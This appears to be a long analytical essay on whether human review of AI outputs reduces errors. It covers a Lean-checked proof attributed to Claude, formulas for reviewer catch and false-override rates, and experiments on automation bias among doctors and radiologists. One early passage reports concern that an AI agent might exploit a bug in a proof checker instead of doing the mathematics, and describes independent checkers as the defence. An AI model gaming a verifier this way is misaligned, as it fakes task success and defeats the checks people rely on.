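1. The formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
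2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's answer.

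The remaining danger was a bug in a checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, since different checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians moved their trust from an enormous neural network to a few small programs that people can read, compare and prove things about.

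This case strongly confirms that people can rely on an output without knowing how a system produced it. But it doesn't support the premise about a competent person at a checkpoint, because the reviewer was software doing work that no human could have done.

Decisions about loans, bail and jobs lack most of what made the Lean check possible. First, there may be no exact statement of what a correct answer is. A lender can define default precisely, for example as three missed payments within two years. But two managers can disagree about what makes a good employee, and two judges can disagree about how much risk justifies keeping a defendant in jail before trial. No checker can settle these disagreements by following rules, because they are about what the rules should be.

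The output also contains too little to check. A Lean proof includes every step needed to establish its conclusion, while a credit model returns only a number. Printing out the model's arithmetic would not be enough, because the loan officer wants to know whether the applicant will repay. That depends on facts that logic alone cannot establish, such as whether the applicant's employer will still be in business next year.

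Loan decisions are also harder to check than proofs because their results come later. The kernel can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it, but it takes years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and for many applicants nobody ever learns. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, or whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back to court. And when a model gives a 55% chance of default, neither repayment nor default shows that it was wrong about that applicant. Only validating the model against the results for many similar applicants can show that.

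Medical imaging falls in between. A radiologist can look at the same X-ray as the model, and a later test may confirm the diagnosis, so the reviewer has independent evidence and some feedback.

Lenders and employers can check some parts of a decision exactly, much as mathematicians check a proof. Software can confirm that the income on file matches the payslip, that the applicant is old enough to borrow, and that the lender followed its own limits on debt. These checks work no matter how the model reached its recommendation. The loan officer still has to judge the model's forecast of whether the applicant will repay, and neither the officer nor the model has data on next year's repayments.

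## How accurate must a reviewer be for a checkpoint to help?

A loan officer with the power to overturn a model's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also overturn decisions it got right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of both failures: overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs, and oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, three rates determine whether a checkpoint reduces errors overall:

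- e, the model error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong before any review.
- h, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects.
- f, the false override rate, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

When there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. The errors that remain after review are the wrong outputs the reviewer missed plus the right outputs the reviewer spoiled:

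error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share h of those errors but also overturns a share f of the correct decisions. Review lowers the error rate only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be justified.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 loan decisions with e = 5%, so 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. An officer with h = 44% corrects 220 of the wrong ones and misses 280. If f = 10%, the officer also overturns 950 sound decisions, and the total number of errors rises from 500 to 1,230. If f = 1%, the officer overturns only 95, and errors fall to 375. The break-even point is 220 / 9,500, or about 2.3%. (The 44% and 10% are borrowed for illustration from Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, where experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching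 videos.)

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they may not be. At f = 10%, the officer corrects 220 errors and makes 950 new ones. Review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 4.3 times as much harm as each new one. A lender whose model mostly errs by approving people who default might accept this trade-off, because a default can cost far more than a lost customer, but the 950 sound applicants whom the officer refused probably would not.

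### Why a better model is harder to improve

If the lender buys a better model with e = 0.5%, the model gets 50 decisions wrong and 9,950 right. An officer who still catches 44% of the errors corrects 22, so the break-even false override rate falls to 22 / 9,950, or about one sound decision in 450 (0.22%). An f of 1%, which cut the first model's errors by a quarter, would now overturn about 100 sound decisions and raise the total from 50 errors to about 128. Even an officer who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if f exceeded about 0.5%.

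A reviewer who corrects a share h of a model's errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs reduces total errors only if f is below h × e / (1 − e), where e is the model's error rate. When e is small, this limit is nearly proportional to e, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors needs a reviewer who makes about a tenth as many false overrides. An officer with h = 44% and f = 10% reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 18.5% of the time.

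This calculation keeps h at 44% while the model improves, but a sensible reviewer might check a better model less carefully. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking AI drafts if the aim is to minimise total time, including time spent later on errors that slip through. In one example, a checker needs five minutes of searching on average to find an error that is there, repairing it takes ten minutes, and an error that slips through costs 600. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

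5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Above that level, the best policy is to check worse models for longer, so that missed errors remain in 0.85% of drafts. If 5% of drafts contain errors, the checker should search for about nine minutes and will catch 83% of the errors. If 2% do, about four minutes is enough, and the catch rate drops to 58%. A better model therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate is too low to justify checking. Lijo's checker never spoils a correct draft. If it sometimes did, checking would be worthwhile only for models with even higher error rates.

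The policy also requires the checker to know how often the model is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, an operator would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Underestimating the rate can let errors through. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer, standing in for a person, checked briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions gave the drafting model's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

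### Seeing errors and being ready to object

The lender could lower a high false override rate by telling officers to object less often, but they would then also catch fewer errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this problem with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect errors (their sensitivity) from how ready they are to report one on given evidence (their response bias). They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though for unfairness somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

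Imagine that each decision gives the officer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The officer objects whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and response bias is where the officer puts the cut-off. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of the same width, then

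sensitivity = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For h = 44% and f = 10%, this gives −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13. The table shows what happens to the first model's 500 errors when an officer with this sensitivity moves the cut-off.

| Readiness to object | False override rate | Catch rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 73% | 2,986 |
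| As in the example | 10% | 44% | 1,230 |
| Low | 1% | 12% | 537 |
| Best possible | 0.08% | 2% | 497 |

At best, this officer removes three errors in 500, and does so by almost never objecting. An officer with h = 44% and f = 1% has a sensitivity of 2.2, nearly twice as high. The second officer is a much better judge of loans, and telling the first to be more cautious would not make the first as good. Better evidence might, because sensitivity depends on how different right and wrong outputs look to the reviewer.

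### Sending doubtful cases to a second examination

A reviewer who objects to a decision can refer it to a colleague instead of overturning it. Suppose the officer with f = 10% passes all 1,170 doubtful cases (220 wrong and 950 right) to a colleague who decides them afresh. A colleague who is right about 90% of them leaves 117 errors. Adding the 280 that the officer missed gives 397, compared with 1,230 if the officer had overturned the decisions. Review helps only if the colleague is right about more than 81% of the doubtful cases, which may be difficult because they include the hardest ones to judge.

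In breast cancer screening, a recall leads only to further examination. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands, each read by two radiologists. The radiologists recalled 3,540 women, of whom 698 had cancer. With about four false alarms for every cancer, treating everyone recalled would be terrible, but for most of the women without cancer, imaging was enough to rule it out. The women without cancer still went through a hospital visit and a good deal of worry, and several hundred of them had a biopsy.

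A second person can also settle disagreements between a reviewer and the model. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the first, people saw the AI's answer and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and when they disagreed, another person who also hadn't seen the AI's answer decided. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the additional person in 22% to 49% of cases.

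The tiebreakers were more accurate overall because they accepted more of the AI's correct answers, and the AI was right in most disagreements. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. An organisation that mainly wants protection from the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer to have the AI advise people, even though this is less accurate overall.

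The calculation also changes when there are more than two possible answers, because the reviewer may recognise that an output is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. If c is the chance that the replacement is right, the error rate after review is e(1 − hc) + (1 − e)f. For the first model, with h = 44% and c = 70%, the officer catches 220 errors but corrects only 154 of them, and the break-even f falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. This problem is far greater for a reviewer who sorts documents into 21 categories or calculates a benefit payment than for one who approves or refuses loans.

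### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose two officers each have h = 44%, so each misses 56% of errors, and the lender corrects an error if either officer finds it. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.56 × 0.56, or 31%, of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, that share stays at 56%.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula for such joint failures, adapted here to two reviewers:

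share missed by both = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This can happen even if they never talk to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose half the model's errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 20% of the easy ones and 92% of the hard ones. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 56%. But two reviewers working separately would both miss 4% of the easy errors and 85% of the hard ones, or 44% overall.

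The Dutch mammograms show how large the effect can be. The two radiologists did not know each other's opinions. By the next screening round, doctors had diagnosed 866 cancers in the screened women. The first reader had found 616 of them, and the second reader found 82 of the 250 that the first had missed, or 33%. A second reader who was as good as the first and made independent mistakes would have found about 71% of them. Some of the cancers that appeared between screenings may not have been visible on any mammogram, which would make them an extreme example of cases that are hard for everyone. Both radiologists could also see whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the woman, which may have influenced them toward the same decision.

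An earlier study of eight radiologists, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, had a similar result. Single readers found 63.9% of cancers on average, and pairs found 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, pairs would have found about 87%.

AI reviewers share blind spots too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so combining different systems helped considerably, though running the same model again found nothing new. All 11 systems missed the other seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would all have missed the same error only about once in 6,500 errors. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader should have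 asked for.

Two officers also raise more false alarms than one. If each has f = 10%, their false alarms are independent, and either can overturn a decision, they will wrongly overturn 19% of the correct ones. The first model's 10,000 decisions would then end up with 1,962 errors, compared with 1,230 with one officer. In the Dutch screening programme, the second reader raised the number of women recalled without cancer from 2,312 to 2,842.

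The reviewer and the model can also share blind spots. Ghanem suggests measuring this by comparing how often a reviewer misses the model's own errors with how often the reviewer misses errors planted by someone else. If the reviewer misses a larger share of the model's own errors, a catch rate measured only on planted errors will overstate how well the checkpoint works.

### When only some outputs reach a person

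A lender can save time by sending officers only the doubtful applications. It might automatically approve applicants with an estimated chance of default below 10%, refuse those above 60%, and have an officer decide the rest. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explains how to choose two such thresholds to get the most correct decisions from a fixed amount of review. Its formulas count errors only among the automatic decisions, which amounts to assuming reviewers are always right.

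For a fallible reviewer, let r be the share of wrong outputs that the lender refers and g the share of right outputs it refers. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − rh) + (1 − e)gf

For the first model, with r = 60% and g = 10%, the officer sees 300 wrong decisions and 950 right ones. With h = 44% and f = 10%, the officer corrects 132 errors and creates 95, which reduces the total from 500 to 463. The same officer would more than double the number of errors by reviewing every decision. Reviewing only the referred decisions helps because 24% of them are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. However, the other 200 wrong decisions are never referred, so even a better officer could not correct them.

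Selective referral therefore depends on a signal that picks out the errors. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested one such signal on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The signal was a score taken from the probabilities the model assigned to the topics, and a hypothetical rule would have referred any output that scored below 0.99. Yorke ran eight versions of the setup, with different instructions or output formats, and compared the model's labels with those of human coders.

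With the default setup, 69.6% of the labels matched the human coding, and the rule referred 36.0% of outputs. Among the outputs it didn't refer, 83.6% matched, so about two thirds of the mismatches were among the referred outputs, and a perfect reviewer could have raised agreement to about 90%. When the instructions asked the model to reason step by step, it was about as accurate, but the same rule referred only 0.9% of outputs. Even a perfect reviewer could then have raised agreement by less than one percentage point. The method sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer, which may partly explain the drop in referrals. An organisation could still use such a score without noticing the problem and truthfully say that people review all uncertain outputs.

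Sending reviewers only the questions on which the setups disagreed would not have solved the problem. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and it differed from the human coders' label, so none of these questions would have reached a reviewer. They account for more than half of the default setup's mismatches. Some may be the coders' mistakes or matters of opinion, because a question can cover several topics but gets only one label.

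When the lender refers an error, the reviewer must still recognise and correct it, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a multi-stage process like this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poor households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states where payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to fund part of them. In the simulation, caseworkers make the decisions, AI flags possible mistakes, and experienced staff check the flags before any money goes out.

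The simulation's main version assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the case file and that staff correct 80% of the genuine errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected (0.8 × 0.8). AI never flags income that an applicant didn't mention, because the file contains no trace of it. If undetectable errors like this made up a quarter of the total (an invented figure), the process would correct only 48% of all errors. The simulation is generous to reviewers because it assumes that a false flag wastes five minutes of their time but never leads them to make a correct payment wrong.

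Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold, and reviewing AI flags brought 19 of them below it. Having staff instead search the cases that a statistical model rated as risky brought 25 below it, even though each check had only a 50% chance of success, because staff could find errors that left no trace in the file. Checking the flags first and then searching the unflagged cases brought 26 below it, typically for about a seventh of the cost of searching by risk alone.

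Chohlas-Wood then varied the assumptions one at a time. Flag review alone succeeded in 21 jurisdictions instead of 19 when the AI flagged every detectable error, and also in 21 when reviewers corrected every genuine error they were shown. It succeeded in all 27 when the AI could also detect unreported income and other false or missing information, even though it still flagged only 80% of errors.

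## Do reviewers catch errors in experiments?

Experiments can measure how many of an AI's wrong outputs reviewers correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and have often planted the errors.

There are two standards for judging the results, and reviewers can meet either one and fail the other. A hospital that already has an accurate system, and is deciding whether a doctor should check it, needs to know whether the reviewed decisions are better than the system's own. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors such a system needs to know whether they do at least as well with it as without it. The comparison with unaided doctors also matters to anyone who relies on doctors to protect patients when the system breaks down.

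### Comparisons with the AI alone and with people alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person received input from the AI and then made the final decision, much as a reviewer does.

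Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gap. But they did 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When the task was to choose between fixed options, as in approving or refusing a loan, the shortfall was 0.27.

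The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
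|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when to overrule the AI. People judging hotel reviews were little better than chance, and they rejected enough of the AI's correct answers to lower accuracy by four points. This is a problem for the argument that human review works as a checkpoint, since organisations often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff.

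A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had a similar result with doctors. Doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026). An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics, argued that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together.

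There are reasons to be cautious about the average. The effects varied enormously between experiments, so the average predicts little about any particular workplace. The baseline is also demanding, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever happens to score higher in the experiment becomes the standard. And *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

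Later evidence suggests that the shortfall persists. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, extract the results and update the averages. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The team's checks of the agents' work were small. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues also found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

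Most of these experiments gave people little chance to get good at reviewing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), while in the other conditions they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero.

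The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (−0.31) and a gain with it (0.30), though the gain is based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn how much to trust them. That's reasonable, but none of the experiments varied only the feedback. A loan officer's situation is closer to the condition without feedback, because it takes years to learn whether a borrower repays.

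### Doctors and a failing AI

Averages over many experiments reveal little about what happens when a system that used to work stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training, and 11 were experienced doctors.

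The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell with each block of ten sounds, from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and zero in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something had broken.

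Half the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before they classified the sound. The others had to classify it and rate their confidence first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, is meant to make reviewers think for themselves. The first answers also gave the researchers a baseline for how well the doctors did without the AI.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. The formula for errors after review implies that they rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one.

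In the second and third blocks, participants did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors, but they did worse than unaided doctors. Unaided accuracy was about the same at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, while accuracy with the AI stayed below that level from the second block on.

In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. Participants caught 58% of these errors and accepted the other 42%. Tossing a coin would have caught about half, and someone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have caught every error by choosing the opposite answer.

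Most of the 48 participants did not notice that the system had become less reliable. Six mentioned it after the experiment, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed.

Cognitive forcing, which had participants classify the sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, didn't help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, these participants ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their first answers were as accurate as usual, but some then switched to the AI's answer. Because there were only two possible answers, each of these switches replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

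The 12.5-point gap is too uncertain to show that cognitive forcing did harm. With 24 people in each group and ten sounds in the block, its margin of error is about 14 points. But Schlicker and colleagues had predicted a benefit and found no sign of one.

The doctors did worse than the AI when it worked well, and worse than unaided doctors when it didn't. Someone who compared them only with the AI could present the last three blocks as a success for human oversight, even though the patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched the system off.

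The experiment has limits. In practice, doctors would also have the patient in front of them, a history and vital signs, and real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. All participants met the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined two faults, so it is unclear which fault produced the final result. On the other hand, the participants had no other patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

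### Wrong advice and experienced reviewers

In the best-known earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same mammograms unaided.

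*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) provides the missing comparison for another task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

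In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, written up as reports with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had one version with a sound estimate and another with an estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each trainee saw only one version of each case. The trainees graded how suspicious the findings were and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

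| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct grade with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80%, 20% | 82%, 46% |
| Brain scans | Rated unremarkable without AI, then with its false alarm | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |
| Breast-imaging reports | Correct next step with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77%, 45% | 91%, 89% |

Less experienced readers were more easily misled in all three experiments. The worst results came when the AI rated a cancer too low. Junior trainees recommended the right next step for 92% of malignant cases when the AI's estimate was sound, and for 48% when it wasn't.

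It is less clear how far experience protects people. The AI barely affected the senior trainees, while the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study lost almost half their accuracy. One possible reason is that the trainees read reports that already described the findings, which gave them firmer evidence to weigh against the AI. The samples were also small, with only ten senior trainees and only 30 readings from the very experienced aneurysm readers.

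Training people about AI itself doesn't seem to be enough. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

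Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the other three. That would mean they usually resisted the errors, though some may never have seen them, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

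The trial can't show a bias toward machines in particular, because it had no group advised by a mistaken colleague and no group without advice. Doctors might do just as badly with bad advice from any source. This limitation does little to strengthen the case for human review, because an error the doctor misses hurts the patient whatever the reason.

### When doctors saw how the patients fared

If the trouble is that participants never learn the right answers, showing them the outcomes should help. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

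The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, which meant about ten fewer treated patients out of 30 and about five fewer recoveries. When asked to rate the drug from 0 to 100, they gave it 70 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the rest. The correct answer was 50 for both.

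In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was now 0. The doctors rated the drug 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

The doctors' own treatment choices helped hide the truth from them. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 11 of the others, so they saw about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second. Anyone who counted these recoveries without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients would conclude that the drug worked and that the labels were right. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug to more of the low-sensitivity patients also rated it more effective for that group.

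The first experiment is a little unfair to the doctors. After treating 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, a doctor will often see recovery rates that differ by 14 points by chance, so keeping some faith in the labels was not foolish. Chance differences between the labels don't explain the high ratings for a useless drug. But people also overrate useless treatments when no AI is involved, so the labels explain only the gap of about 20 points between the groups.

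The doctors also had only the label and the outcome to judge by, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. With those reservations, the study shows that feedback does not solve the problem when outcomes are noisy. This is consistent with Berger and colleagues, who say that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt and the case contains useful clues.

### Seeing an error and letting it stand

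A reviewer who doubts an output must also act on that doubt. In the breast-imaging study, trainees graded the findings correctly in 93 of the 150 assessments they made with a misleading AI estimate. But in 18 of those 93 (19%), they recommended the next step that fitted the AI's estimate instead of their own grade, so a trainee could recognise the signs of cancer and still not send the patient for a biopsy.

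Dusunceli Atman and colleagues take this to mean that trainees describe findings independently but defer to the AI when they have to act on them. The evidence for this is mixed. The trainees didn't record a plan before they saw the AI's estimate, so there is no record of anyone changing one. They also report that the reverse, a wrong grade with the right next step, happened in only 4.3% of assessments, but the paper's own totals rule this out. Trainees recommended the right next step 101 times, and at most 75 of those can have come with a correct grade, so at least 26 (17%) came with a wrong one. The 18 cases still show that trainees can grade a finding correctly and then choose the wrong next step.

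The experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos also noticed more than they acted on. Their 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate were used earlier. Dong and colleagues had 12 experts score 12 videos on their own, then showed them the AI's scores and reasons and told them to verify the scores, not copy them. The AI's scores included 26 planted errors, each at least two points off on a five-point scale. An error counted as caught if the expert marked disagreement with the score. Experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors, and 55% of four-point errors. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

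After disagreeing with the AI, the experts mostly moved on. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. This did little harm in the experiment because each expert's own score still stood. But where an AI's output takes effect unless someone overturns it, an error would go uncorrected if the reviewer disagreed without saying so.

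These figures depend on what counts as an error, and the quality of teaching is partly a matter of taste. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, and a single researcher decided the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The researchers had also removed any planted error that an expert could not have checked from the video. Catch rates could be much lower for errors that require outside knowledge. In one biology video, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, an error that the AI noticed and all 12 experts had missed.

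### Where review worked

People do correct machines in some of these experiments. The bird-watchers overruled the AI at the right moments, and senior trainees rejected misleading cancer estimates nearly every time. The AI also helped the experts on teaching when the researchers had left its scores unchanged. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, although a second look might have helped without any AI.

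The strongest favourable evidence comes from large hospital trials. In a Swedish breast-screening programme, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual-reading group, and cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). That share would probably have fallen if they had acted on every false mark the AI made. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients, compared with 40% without it.

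These trials compare doctors who have AI with usual care, so they don't show whether the AI would have done better alone. Unlike in the heart-sound experiment, the AI was working. But the trials fit a pattern in which reviewers do well when the AI points at something they can inspect for themselves, and when they are good at the task without it.

### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. The aneurysm study supports it most directly, because the same readers judged the same scans with and without the false alarm. It is less clear whether it matters that the advice came from a machine, since none of these experiments gave people the same wrong advice from a human. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which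 human expertise swayed people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a tendency to defer to advice from any source.

Anchoring is a different mechanism, in which people who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little. This could explain why the inexperienced readers saw aneurysms they didn't see without the AI. But if anchoring were the main problem, having people commit to their own answer first should solve it, and it didn't in the heart-sound experiment. The teaching experts also scored first, but mostly kept their scores. They had heard that the assistant could be wrong, whereas the doctors had heard that theirs was 96% accurate, which may account for some of the difference.

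People can also become less vigilant as they get used to a system that works. Spatola found that people relied increasingly on AI that simply gave them answers, and that this made them worse at detecting even obvious errors later. The heart-sound results fit this account, since the AI began well and then failed. Tiredness probably doesn't explain those results, because the doctors' unaided answers didn't get worse.

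Rare errors may be especially easy to miss. A reviewer who expects almost every output to be right will want stronger evidence before objecting, which signal detection theory calls a shift in response bias. The support comes mainly from studies of disease prevalence. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists judge a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, far more than in real screening. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' summary of the earlier findings, radiologists become more willing to report cancer when it is common, and AI support strengthens this shift.

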